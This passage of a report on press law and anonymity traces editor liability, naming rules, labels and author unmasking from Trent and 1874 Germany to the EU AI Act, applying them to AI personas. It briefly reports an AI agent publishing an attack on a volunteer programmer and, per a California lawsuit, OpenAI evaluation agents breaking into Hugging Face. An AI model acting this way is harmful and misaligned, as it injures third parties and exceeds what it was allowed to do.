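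Sweden protects the author instead. Under its Freedom of the Press Act of 1949, which is part of the constitution, the responsible editor alone is liable for a newspaper's contents, and the law treats everything in the paper as if the editor had approved it. Contributors and sources have a right to stay anonymous. Officials may not try to find out who they are, except when investigating a few serious crimes such as espionage, and a journalist who exposes a source without permission commits a crime.

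A Belgian publisher facing liability has a strong reason to name a hidden author, whereas a Swedish editor can't avoid liability by naming one. Belgium's rule is fairer in one respect, because it punishes the person who wrote the words. But Sweden's rule is better at influencing what the paper publishes next, because the editor chooses the content and knows they will be held liable for it. This works only if the editor really controls what is published.

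Germany has since moved some way towards Sweden. The 1874 law survived, with an interruption under the Nazis, until the federal states replaced it in the 1960s. The *Press Law for the Free and Hanseatic City of Hamburg* (1965) kept the responsible editor, who must normally be an adult living in the country, and dropped the old list of printers and distributors. In an introduction to the law, Burkhard Schaffeld explains that everyone involved in producing a periodical, including the printers, may refuse to tell a court who wrote something. He adds that the editor must personally know what will appear and may not delegate the reading.

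### Editors hired to go to prison

A newspaper that expected prosecutions could name someone expendable as its editor. Germans called this person a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because *sitzen* means both to sit and to be in jail. He put his name in the imprint and served the sentences while the people who really ran the paper kept working.

Article 18 was supposed to prevent this. Anyone who knowingly gave false details about a responsible editor could get up to six months in prison, and so could a publisher who knowingly allowed it. But as Gerland read the law, the responsible editor only had to accept the responsibility, not do any editing, and a paper could name a different person in every issue. It was therefore hard to show that a man who had agreed to be the scapegoat was a false editor. Even if prosecutors proved it, the penalty could be lighter than the sentence he had agreed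 to serve.

A genuine editor could still shield a writer. In October 1903 a Berlin court sentenced an editor of *Vorwärts*, the Social Democrats' main newspaper, to nine months for insulting the Kaiser. *The Sensitive Emperor* (1903), a cable printed in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, gives his name as Leids. He had published a story, based on a letter, about an imperial stronghold at Spandau, near Berlin. He told the court he was convinced the letter was authentic but refused to say who had written it. By defending the letter he more or less admitted that he had considered it before choosing to print it, so naming the writer would probably not have saved him under Article 20. The same cable reports that another editor received five months for libelling an official at the Crown Prince's court, and that three provincial socialist editors, one of them a member of parliament, received various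 sentences.

These men went to prison, but the newspaper did not suffer much. Lange (2024) explains in *Tendenz und Inhalt des Blattes ergeben sich aus seinem offiziellen Charakter* that *Vorwärts* belonged to the party, and by 1912 it had 165,500 subscribers. The state was punishing individuals for what an organisation did, and the organisation could replace them.

Prison didn't disgrace them either. Alex Hall (1974), in *By Other Means*, notes that socialist papers printed the release dates of their prisoners and sometimes encouraged readers to welcome them at the gates. De Groot, in *Political Offenders vs. Common Criminals*, writes that lawyers of the time broadly agreed that political offenders deserved milder treatment than ordinary criminals and should not normally lose their civil rights. Article 8 barred anyone without civil rights from being a responsible editor, so an editor who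 kept his rights was free to return to his job. The consensus came under strain in the 1890s, when the authorities tried harder to have Social Democrats convicted as common criminals.

Still, the threat of prosecution sometimes made newspapers more cautious. In 1895 the editors of *Vorwärts* and two other socialist papers went to prison for libelling a policeman called Münter in their comments on a controversial perjury trial in Essen. Other socialists criticised the *Frankfurter Volksstimme* for its more timid coverage, and the paper explained that threats of legal action had intimidated it, though the critics of the trial may well have been right. According to Hall, German courts sentenced Social Democrats to at least 433 years of imprisonment in all between 1890 and the summer of 1895. That was a higher yearly rate than under the laws that had banned the party's organisations from 1878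 to 1890, though the total covers all kinds of offences, not only those of the press.

### An AI author with a human editor

The closest thing to a responsible editor for an AI persona is probably the arrangement behind Claude's Corner, a newsletter of essays by Claude Opus 3, a model that the AI company Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff interviewed the model about its retirement. It expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" without having to respond to users, and the staff suggested a blog. Anthropic committed to at least three months of weekly essays. Its staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they do not edit the essays and have promised a high bar for vetoing any. Anthropic adds that the model does not speak for the company and that the company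 does not necessarily endorse what the model writes.

A German prosecutor of the 1890s would have found this case easier than most newspaper cases, because Anthropic reads every essay in advance, can stop it, and publishes it. An editor who had done the same with a libellous article would hardly have escaped liability by saying he disagreed with it. Nor could Anthropic pass the liability back to the author, a model that no court can try or fine, so it would stop with the company. Disclaiming the views is still reasonable, since newspapers print letters they disagree with and readers should know whose opinions they are reading. But a disclaimer doesn't settle who must answer for publishing those opinions.

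The announcement does not name the reviewer, so nobody is in the position of E. Heine in Hamburg. This may be an advantage for an injured reader, because a company has more money than an editor and cannot send a stand-in to serve its sentence. But it also means that no particular person has a strong reason to read carefully. The company has more influence over later essays than an editor in Heine's day had, because it also chooses the prompts. It planned to experiment with them, sometimes giving the model its earlier essays or recent news. Because it promised to veto sparingly, it would have to explain itself if it began to veto often.

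One essay a week is also very little to read. Gerland's opponents objected that no editor could know everything in a large newspaper, and he replied that the paper should appoint several, each with a section. That would still work for a persona with a few dozen public posts a day, but not for a chatbot that holds millions of private conversations at once, because no staff could read the replies before the users do. The company can filter replies automatically, test the system in advance and limit who may use it. Holding the company responsible for those decisions is closer to the design claims in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI than to anything in newspaper law.

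### When the operator is hidden

The roles in the 1874 law are easy to assign when one firm does almost everything, but harder for the other two kinds of persona.

| Role in 1874 | Claude's Corner | "Jessica Foster", the invented soldier | A persona whose only operator has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible editor | Anthropic | The hidden operator | Nobody |
| Publisher | Anthropic | The hidden operator | Nobody |
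| Printer | Anthropic | Whichever services made the pictures | The firm that rents out the servers |
| Distributor | The newsletter service | Instagram | Any platform that carries the posts |

With Foster, the only party the public could easily find was Meta, Instagram's owner, which was in the newsagent's position. Under a rule like Article 21, Meta would have been liable for anything criminal in the posts unless it could show it had taken proper care or could identify an operator whom the courts could reach. In the United States, however, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has long protected platforms from most liability for what their users post.

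Under a cascade, the cheapest protection for a platform such as Meta would be to collect proof of identity from every account holder. That would help people injured by a hidden operator, but it would endanger people such as the Venezuelan reporters who hid behind AI presenters. Sweden's rule suits the reporters better, because Connectas, the organisation behind those presenters, could answer for the broadcasts as responsible editor while the reporters stayed hidden. But Connectas is based in Colombia, and a residence requirement like that of Article 8 would oblige it to put someone within reach of the government it was reporting on.

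Any such law would probably bring back the sitting editor. A firm that runs hundreds of personas could pay somebody to be their named contact, or register a shell company with one director who knew nothing about the posts. Banning false names would not be enough, since the person would be real and willing. A better test would be whether the named person can actually log in, stop a post and shut the persona down. Investigators could check that, whereas a German court in 1890 would have had trouble proving who really edited a paper.

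If an operator runs a persona on a private copy of an openly downloadable model, the developer sees none of its output and cannot withdraw the model. That developer resembles the manufacturer of a printing press, who was not on the German list. In 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, who could not see who was operating it. Blaming the model's developer in such a case means blaming someone who had never read the article.

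### Making the developer answer

American politicians have begun to look at developers anyway. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because AI agents that the company was running in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The allegation resembles the charge of negligence in Article 21, since California does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. But OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so the case will not settle who is responsible when the two are unconnected.

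The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, deals with developers more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The word "unintended" may matter a great deal for personas. If an agent invents an accusation on its own, the developer seems a natural defendant. But if a hidden operator instructs a persona to spread the same accusation, the developer could argue that the clause does not apply because somebody intended the act.

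The clause would also put pressure on developers who release their models openly. They could not correct a copy that a stranger was running, so they would have to make the model safer before release, insure themselves, or stop releasing it. A developer abroad might do none of these. An American harmed by its model would then be in much the same position as the Hamburg police inspector whose accuser lived in Zurich, and would have to look further down the list for someone to sue.

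## Laws that require a name, a registration or a label

Press laws that punish a printer or an editor take effect only after something has gone wrong. Other laws try to let readers or officials learn something about the source beforehand, in one of three ways. Some require a printed name on the work, where every reader can see it. Some require the name to be lodged with an intermediary, such as a printer or a website, that passes it on only under certain conditions. Others require a label that tells readers what kind of source they are dealing with, for example that a machine wrote the text, and need not identify anyone. Ohio law required a printed name on Margaret McIntyre's tax leaflet. Under a lodging rule she could have left her name with the print shop, and under a labelling rule the leaflet might have said only that a private citizen had written it.

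### The Council of Trent and the title page

On 8 April 1546 the Council of Trent, the assembly that set out the Catholic Church's answer to Protestantism, banned the printing of any book on sacred matters without its author's name. The bishops complained that printers were issuing Bibles and commentaries with no press named, or an invented one, and, worse, without the author's name. Their decree, translated in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent*, also barred anyone from selling or even keeping a book on sacred matters until the local bishop had examined and approved it. The approval had to appear at the front of the book, and the bishop had to give it free of charge. Offenders faced a fine and anathema, a formal curse that cut them off from the Church.

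People who circulated unapproved works in manuscript risked the same penalties as printers, and anyone who owned or read such a work and would not reveal the author was treated as the author. This resembles the German cascade of 1874, except that it could make people liable who had only owned or read the work and had no part in publishing it.

Johnson-DeBaufre, in *Today in History*, describes the kinds of books that worried the Church. In the 1530s the religious writer Sebastian Franck published his *Paradoxa* in Ulm with no printer or place on the title page, but the city expelled him in 1539. In 1544 Celio Secondo Curione published a collection of satires that gave its place of publication as "Eleutheropolis", or Freedom City. One of its contributors asked Pope Paul III how much he would pay for silence. A printer in a Protestant city had little reason to obey a Catholic bishop, so a naming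 rule was bound to work best on authors and printers who already wanted to stay on good terms with the Church.

According to Bridwell Library's *The Council of Trent on Suspected and Pernicious Books*, the council found at its eighteenth session, in 1562, that suspect books had "increased beyond measure". The rule may still have prevented some, since nobody knows how many would have appeared without it. Johnson-DeBaufre credits the rule with the more lasting effect of helping to settle what belongs on a title page.

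### France makes its journalists sign

In July 1850 the French National Assembly was debating a bill to make newspapers pay larger deposits and a stamp duty. A deputy called Tinguy moved that newspaper articles should also carry their writers' signatures. The Spectator reported that opponents barely argued against the amendment because nobody expected it to pass. It passed by 313 votes to 281. The committee in charge of the bill then tried to weaken the requirement by applying it only to the manuscript, but the Assembly rejected that by 378 to 255 and kept the rule that names be printed.

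The law of 16 July, as the Bulletin des lois records it, required a signature on every newspaper article that discussed politics, philosophy or religion, and on articles of any length, in any kind of paper, that discussed the acts or opinions of citizens. The fine for a missing signature was 500 francs for the first offence and 1,000 for each one after that. A false signature carried a fine of 1,000 francs and six months in prison for the person who signed, the real author and the paper's responsible publisher. A colleague who signed for a nervous writer therefore took a serious risk, though only people inside the office were likely to know who had written what.

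Karl Marx thought the signatures harmed newspapers. Some years earlier, as an editor in Cologne, he had refused to tell the Prussian governor of the province who wrote an unsigned report, and had instead collected evidence for its claims. In *The Class Struggles in France* he argued that an unsigned press had seemed to express public opinion at large, whereas signatures turned a newspaper into a collection of individual contributions. Supporters of the amendment could have agreed and called this an improvement, because readers would no longer mistake one man's view for the nation's.

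The effect of the signature requirement is hard to separate from that of the law's other provisions. A political daily in Paris now had to deposit 24,000 francs with the treasury and pay five centimes of stamp duty on each sheet. An editor's note in CUNY's *18th Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* lists the law among the measures that virtually abolished press freedom in France. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the president who signed it, seized power the following year. When France restored a free press in 1881, legislators dropped the deposit and did not ask writers to sign. Project Gutenberg's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse* shows that a newspaper only had to declare its title, its printer and the name and address of a manager to the public prosecutor.

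### A name left with the printer

Printers in Boston had tried asking writers to leave their names with them in October 1787, during the debate over the proposed United States Constitution. Benjamin Russell, printer of the Massachusetts Centinel, was a keen Federalist, or supporter of the Constitution. A critic signing himself "Lucius" sent him some observations on it, noting that other printers had published similar pieces. In the Centinel of 10 October, Russell refused to print them unless Lucius left his name, "to be made publick if desired". He said all his other writers on the subject had agreed to this. He also called Lucius a "hidden enemy" whose falsehoods might deceive readers who took him for a friend of the country.

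Six days later a writer in the Massachusetts Gazette, using the pseudonym "A Citizen", urged every printer to adopt the same rule. He feared that foreign and domestic enemies would pass for patriots, and he could not imagine an honest man objecting. The Gazette's printer, John Wincoll Allen, announced that most citizens wanted the rule and that he would apply it to pieces on the Constitution.

Yet on the same day, Allen asked his customers to stop inquiring who had written some critical paragraphs the week before. The Massachusetts Gazette explained that the writer had seen how people treated Elbridge Gerry and the governors Edmund Randolph and George Clinton, who had objected to the Constitution openly. Allen kept the secret, but the writer promised to publish nothing more on the subject.

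Critics elsewhere soon objected too. Natelson (2015), in *Does "the Freedom of the Press" Include a Right to Anonymity?*, quotes a Philadelphia editor who likened asking an unpopular writer for his name to saying "Give me a stick, and I will break your head." A New York essayist called "Detector" argued that forced disclosure violated press freedom even if printers applied it to both sides. Defenders of disclosure replied that readers needed the name to judge a writer's motives.

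Historians disagree about whether Russell applied his rule to both sides. *Massachusetts Newspapers during Ratification*, from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), says that he demanded names only from opponents of the Constitution, while Natelson thinks the rule covered everyone. Russell's notice fits either reading, since he said that all his writers had agreed to be named but threatened to refuse only "like productions". Either way, the burden fell mainly on opponents, because most newspapers in the state were Federalist and critics had more to fear from exposure.

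On 27 October the Massachusetts Centinel denied a legislator's charge that it had refused pieces on the Constitution, although it had publicly turned Lucius away. Russell dropped the rule under criticism within a month of announcing it. According to CSAC, Allen's Gazette later printed more original material against the Constitution than any other paper in the state. Edward Powars's American Herald, which had not asked contributors for their names, suffered most. Federalists cancelled their subscriptions, and it closed in Boston the following June.

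One of the loudest critics of the Boston rule published twelve essays against the Constitution in Philadelphia under the name "Philadelphiensis". Teaching American History's *Philadelphiensis I* opens with the claim that people who try to stop free discussion must have a bad cause. In March 1788 Francis Hopkinson, a judge and poet writing as "A.B.", named the author as Benjamin Workman, a mathematics tutor at the University of Pennsylvania who had recently arrived from Ireland. Hopkinson's letter, reprinted in *The Anti-Federalist Essays of Philadelphiensis*, described Workman and his friends writing inflammatory pieces in a schoolroom until midnight, and invited the university's trustees to consider whether to keep employing him.

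Another pseudonymous writer argued that Workman had no business questioning the country's leaders because he had not been in the country during the Revolution. Supporters of disclosure had said readers needed this kind of fact, but Workman's opponents used it to dismiss him instead of answering his essays. A fellow essayist, in Teaching American History's *Centinel 17*, replied that the public should consider only the merits of the writing, then threatened to reveal disgraceful things about Hopkinson. Workman never quite admitted to writing the essays, insisting only that he was nobody's hired scribbler.

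No printer seems to have betrayed Workman, whose essays appeared outside Boston, but the episode explains why writers cared so much about when a printer would reveal a name. Russell and Allen offered to tell anyone who asked. A Philadelphia printer was much stricter in 1782, when the governor asked him who had written a piece in the Freeman's Journal. Another contributor accused him of treachery for answering. The printer replied that the governor had asked only whether he was at liberty to say, and that he had first obtained the author's permission. He said he would not have given the name without it, even though the author had never asked him to keep it secret.

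The Independent Gazetteer, another Philadelphia paper, set out a middle course in its prospectus the same year. If a writer attacked someone's character and the victim had good reason to ask who he was, the printer would notify the writer and let him object before revealing his name. Natelson finds that officials of the period could demand a name only when a text seemed to fall under a recognised offence, such as libel, and that a printer who refused might have to answer for it himself. He concludes that freedom of the press originally included a right to anonymity. He admits that explicit statements are scarce, and his case relies heavily on the fact that nobody in the Boston dispute proposed a government rule.

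### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to check the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment, usually by asking for a name and a resident registration number, which every citizen has for life. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site kept their real name and disclosed it only on an official or legal demand. The rule first applied to portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000.

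The Korean rule was meant to reduce abuse, but its measured effect was small. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 per cent of messages in 2007 to 13.0 per cent a year later. The comparison had no control group, so something other than the rule might explain even that change.

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) found that swearing and similar abuse fell by as much as 30 per cent overall, a much larger drop than the regulator found. But most of the people who changed their behaviour posted only once or twice. The heaviest commenters carried on much as before, presumably because they had learned that insulting strangers under a registered identity had no consequences.

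In 2009 Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than check users' identities as South Korean law required, but users could get round the block by choosing another country in their settings. In July 2011 hackers broke into the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, which belonged to the same company, and took the details of about 35 million users in a country of some 50 million people. Korean companies had also collected registration numbers for other reasons, but the legal duty to check identities gave them a reason to keep doing so.

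The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. The judges saw no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and thought that the police could trace offenders by less sweeping means, such as internet addresses. They also weighed the risks that personal data would leak and that some people would keep quiet rather than register.

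### Identity checks that depend on reach

The Korean threshold depended on the size of the website, so even someone with few readers had to register to comment on a big portal. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes basing the threshold on the size of the account's audience. A platform would combine followers, shares and views into a "reach score", and one viral post would be enough to move an account to a higher tier. Small accounts could stay pseudonymous with no further duties. Above a first threshold, the platform would check the account holder's government identity document and keep the result private. Above a second, posts with political, health or financial claims would go to independent fact-checkers before the platform promoted them widely.

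If Instagram had worked this way, the operator of "Jessica Foster", the invented soldier with a million followers, would have had to prove their identity long before a newspaper asked about her service record. Meta could also have recognised the operator if they came back with a new character.

The proposal's evidence comes from Reddit, a network of volunteer-moderated discussion forums. Khachaturov and colleagues find that moderators add stricter entry rules as their forums grow. Small forums may require 50 points of "karma", a score based on other users' votes, while the largest often require more than 1,000. On one forum where people answer questions from the public, moderators check who the guests are but let them keep a pseudonym. This shows that volunteers can run such checks and that users tolerate them. But karma doesn't identify a user, and users who dislike one forum's rules can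 move to another, which would not let them avoid a national law.

A threshold also gives operators a reason to stay under it. Someone with 300 personas of 9,000 followers each could reach 2.7 million people without any persona passing a limit of 10,000. The platform would have to detect that one person ran all 300, and if it could do that reliably, it would have less need for the identity documents. Khachaturov and colleagues leave the exact formula for later work. Their scheme also doesn't remove the danger that ended the Korean rule, since the platforms would hold a list of their most influential pseudonymous users.

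### Identifiers for AI agents

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the identity to the software instead. Its opening example is an AI agent that buys a laptop for its owner from a merchant's agent. Each side needs to know whom it is dealing with and who will pay if something goes wrong. Existing schemes give agents names, directories and digital keys, but a key proves only that somebody has it, not which person is operating the agent or whether the agent still runs the same program.

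The BAID system has three parts. The agent checks its owner's biometric features, so that nobody else can operate it. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly alter, records which verified person owns each agent. When the agent deals with a merchant, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the program now running is the one recorded on the blockchain. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

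BAID would also partly address the risk exposed by the Korean data breach. An approved institution checks a person's documents once and issues a signed credential. The holder can then prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name, so websites would hold far less data worth stealing. However, if the public register shows that forty personas belong to one verified account, readers can recognize a fake crowd, but anyone who identifies the person behind one persona can also link that person to the other thirty-nine. The Venezuelan reporters who used AI presenters to hide their identities in 2024 would have good reason to avoid such a register.

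Lin and colleagues want every agent tied to a responsible human because the law does not treat AI as a person. A persona built this way should stop working soon after its owner dies, because nobody else could pass the biometric check. But someone who wants an untraceable persona will build one without the check. Identifiers will spread where the other party can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent, as a merchant can. Social media readers rarely check identifiers, so the platform would have to refuse unidentified agents for them.

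### Article 50 and the machine's label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, Europe's main rule for AI personas, requires a label but not a name. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides the duties between the provider, roughly what this report calls the developer, and the deployer, roughly the operator.

Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must also put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market a few extra months to meet the marking requirement.

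Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. It must also disclose that text is AI-generated when it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Breaches can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

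The rule about text exempts the deployer from labelling if humans have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. European lawmakers have in effect accepted a responsible editor as a substitute for a label. That is reasonable, since a reader harmed by an article needs someone to complain to more than a note about how it was written. But "review" could mean a careful check or a glance at the headline, and an operator with hundreds of posts a day has a strong incentive to only glance.

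The Act's wording does not clearly cover invented people. The operator of "Jessica Foster" could argue that a soldier who never existed does not resemble any existing person. A regulator would first have to find the operator, then argue that the pictures resembled real places or a real army. The duty to mark images at the source is the more useful of the two against a hidden operator, because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

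The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people can remove, forge or degrade such marks with fairly simple processing, and that companies use them inconsistently. A forged mark may do more harm than a missing one, because it could make a genuine recording of a politician look fake.

### What labels do to readers

Even when a label reaches the reader, it may change less than lawmakers expect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95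 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024, *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*) found that labeling a headline as AI-generated made readers rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written it entirely, without supervision.

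The two results are compatible. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message for themselves, so its author may matter little, but they have to take the facts in a headline on trust. If so, a label would do more good on a persona that reports events than on one that argues. Neither experiment tested people who had spent months following a character they liked, and such followers may react quite differently on learning that the character is a machine.

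### Labels that leave out the sponsor

Since November 2023, British law has required paid political advertisements online to carry a digital imprint with the name and address of the promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) and of anyone on whose behalf it is published. Parties, candidates and registered campaigners must also put an imprint on much of their unpaid material. Today's equivalents of McIntyre, ordinary people who post political opinions without paying to promote them, do not need one.

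In October 2025, the European Union began requiring political advertisements to carry a label and information about their sponsors. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising there in response. Their withdrawal stopped some undisclosed advertising and much honest advertising, and it left paid influencers and unlabelled accounts with less competition.

Campaigns often left AI labels off their videos in the 2026 American midterm elections. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 per cent did not disclose it. Many of these may not have broken any rule, because state laws vary and no general federal law requires such a label. These were also the easy cases, since researchers already knew that they were looking at political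 advertising.

The "ghost creators" in Tani's report for Semafor that September, who were human actors performing AI-written material, are much harder to cover with a labeling rule. A rule about AI-made faces would not apply because their faces were real, and a rule about published text might not apply because they were speaking. Federal election rules require a disclaimer on many advertisements that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website, but they do not clearly cover someone who is paid to post a video on their own account. An actor could truthfully say that no AI had generated the video, and viewers would still not know who had paid for it.

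## Finding the author afterwards

When authors ignored rules that required a name, officials and injured readers had to search for them, and have tried torture, rewards, court orders and statistics. Establishing who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous work is called unmasking. It answers the first of the four questions, whether anyone can find a person behind the text, but someone still has to make that person explain themselves.

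### Hunting Martin Marprelate and the Drapier

In October 1588 a writer calling himself "Martin Marprelate, gentleman" began publishing pamphlets that mocked the bishops of the Church of England by name. English rules allowed presses almost nowhere outside London and required church approval for most books, so Martin used a secret press. The first title page gave the place of printing as "oversea, in Europe, within two furlongs of a bouncing priest". The press was in a house at East Molesey, a short way up the Thames from London.

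Elizabeth I's government could not find Martin, so it hunted for the press, which sympathisers kept moving by cart between country houses in the Midlands. In August 1589 a printer called John Hodgkins was unloading it at Warrington when some type fell out, and he told bystanders it was shot. The Earl of Derby's men caught him and two assistants near Manchester soon afterwards. Interrogators in London tortured Hodgkins. Henry Sharpe, a Northampton bookbinder, told them where the press had been and who had sheltered it. The court of Star Chamber fined several of the hosts.

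Martin published only one more pamphlet after the raid, so the hunt did affect his publishing, but nobody proved who he was. John Penry, a Welsh preacher who had managed the press, fled to Scotland. The authorities hanged him in 1593 after he returned, on a sedition charge based on other writings. Job Throkmorton, a Warwickshire landowner whom most modern scholars consider the main author, denied being Martin and died a free man in 1601.

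On 27 October 1724 the Lord Lieutenant of Ireland and his council offered £300 to anyone who, within six months, identified the author of a letter signed "M. B., Drapier". It was the fourth in a series, supposedly by a Dublin shopkeeper, that urged people to refuse the copper coins that William Wood, an English ironmaster, had obtained a patent to mint for Ireland. The fourth letter also told the Irish that they had a right to be as free as the English. Much of Dublin already knew that the Drapier was Jonathan Swift, the dean of St Patrick's Cathedral, but nobody claimed the money. Instead, people passed round a Bible verse about another Jonathan, whom the Israelites refused to let die because he had saved them.

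The authorities also jailed the printer, John Harding. When a Dublin grand jury refused to condemn a further pamphlet by Swift on the affair, the chief justice dismissed the jurors and summoned others, who instead condemned anyone trying to pass Wood's coins. Wood gave up his patent in 1725. The council strongly suspected Swift but needed a witness to swear in court that he was the author. A reward produces such a witness only if somebody wants the author caught, and the Drapier's neighbours supported him.

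### What a judge asks before naming a speaker

People who post under a pseudonym online usually leave an email or internet address with a website or an internet provider. In the United States, someone who thinks a post has libelled them can sue "John Doe" and ask a judge to order the company to hand over those details. Because *McIntyre* gives anonymous speech constitutional protection, judges have had to decide how strong a case the plaintiff needs before they order this.

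In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out a five-step test for deciding when a plaintiff can learn an anonymous poster's name. Dendrite, a software company, wanted to identify someone who had written on a Yahoo message board that it had changed its accounting to make its earnings look better and that its president was secretly trying to sell the company. The court held that a plaintiff must first try to tell the poster about the request, for instance with a notice on the same message board, and allow time to reply. The plaintiff must then set out the exact words at issue, make a claim that the law recognises, and offer some evidence for each part of that claim. Finally, the judge weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite failed because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

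*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) began when someone called "Proud Citizen" wrote on a Delaware newspaper's website that Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, was paranoid and showed signs of mental deterioration. The trial judge thought Cahill only had to be suing in good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because people could sue just to learn a critic's name and retaliate. It kept the duty to notify the poster and required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out a case that no reasonable jury could decide for the plaintiff. It dropped the final weighing step because it thought the summary judgment standard already balanced the two sides' interests. It also excused plaintiffs who are public figures from proving actual malice at this stage, since nobody can show what an unknown person was thinking. Cahill still lost, because the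 court thought readers would take the insults as opinion.

The Delaware judges had reason to worry about plaintiffs who sue only to learn a critic's name. In 2009 a New York court ordered Google to identify a blogger who had called the model Liskula Cohen a "skank". The blogger turned out to be an acquaintance, and Cohen soon dropped her libel suit.

Both tests resemble the compromise that the Independent Gazetteer of Philadelphia offered in 1782, when it promised to let a writer object before it revealed his name. Like that promise, they depend on an intermediary who knows something about the author's identity. If a user registered with a false name and hid their internet address, the company may have nothing useful to hand over.

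### Counting "upon"

When no witness will talk and no company holds a record, an author may still be identifiable from the text. Stylometry identifies authors by statistical patterns in their writing, and its most famous test was *The Federalist*. Hamilton and Madison had left conflicting accounts of who wrote which essays. Three of the fifteen disputed essays were at least partly joint work, and each of the other twelve was by one man or the other. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the American statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine who wrote those twelve.

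Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Words tied to a subject would mostly reflect what an essay was about. Mosteller and Wallace therefore concentrated on small words that writers choose without much thought. Hamilton used "upon" about 3.24 times per thousand words, while Madison, who preferred "on", used it about 0.23 times.

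Suppose a disputed essay has 2,000 words. At those rates, Hamilton would use "upon" six or seven times in it, and Madison would probably not use it at all. If the word turns up at random at each man's usual rate, the chance of an essay with no "upon" is about 63 per cent for Madison and 0.15 per cent for Hamilton. The ratio of these chances gives odds of roughly 410 to 1 for Madison. One "upon" in the essay cuts the odds to about 29 to 1, and two cut them to 2 to 1. With three, the odds are nearly 7 to 1 for Hamilton.

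These odds are multiplied by whatever odds the historical evidence already suggested, and by the odds from other words. The main study used thirty words. Mosteller and Wallace also allowed for the fact that words cluster. A writer may use "upon" several times in one essay and hardly at all in the next, so its absence from an essay is less surprising than the simple calculation implies. This correction made the odds smaller, but the study still attributed all twelve essays to Madison. The lowest odds were 80 to 1, for number 55, and 800 to 1, for number 56.

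The conditions were unusually good because there were only two candidates, and both had left plenty of signed prose on similar subjects. Junius, whose printers the British government prosecuted in 1770, was harder to identify because there were dozens of suspects. In 1962 the Swedish linguist Alvar Ellegård compared Junius's letters with about a million words by other writers of the time. He listed several hundred words and phrases that Junius used unusually often or rarely, then checked which suspects shared those preferences. Philip Francis, a clerk in the War Office, fitted much better than anyone else.

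Earlier scholars had suspected Francis, partly because of his handwriting, and most historians now accept that he was the author, though this remains unproven. He never admitted it. In 1773 ministers gave him a seat on the council that governed Bengal, at £10,000 a year. He died in 1818, long before Ellegård's answer could have led any forum to question him.

Stylometric analysis of "Q" came much sooner. From October 2017, Q posted messages on anonymous forums claiming inside knowledge of a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child abusers. Wu Ming Foundation's *La Q di Qomplotto* describes an analysis of nearly 5,000 of the posts by OrphAnalytics, a Swiss company. The company concluded that one person wrote the messages on 4chan until 1 December 2017 and that another then took over on a rival forum, 8chan.

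In February 2022 the New York Times reported that OrphAnalytics and two French researchers, Florian Cafiero and Jean-Baptiste Camps, had separately attributed Q's posts to two men. OrphAnalytics compared sequences of three characters, while the French pair trained software on samples of the suspects' writing. Both teams matched the early posts to Paul Furber, a South African software developer who had promoted Q from the start, and the later ones to Ron Watkins, who ran 8chan.

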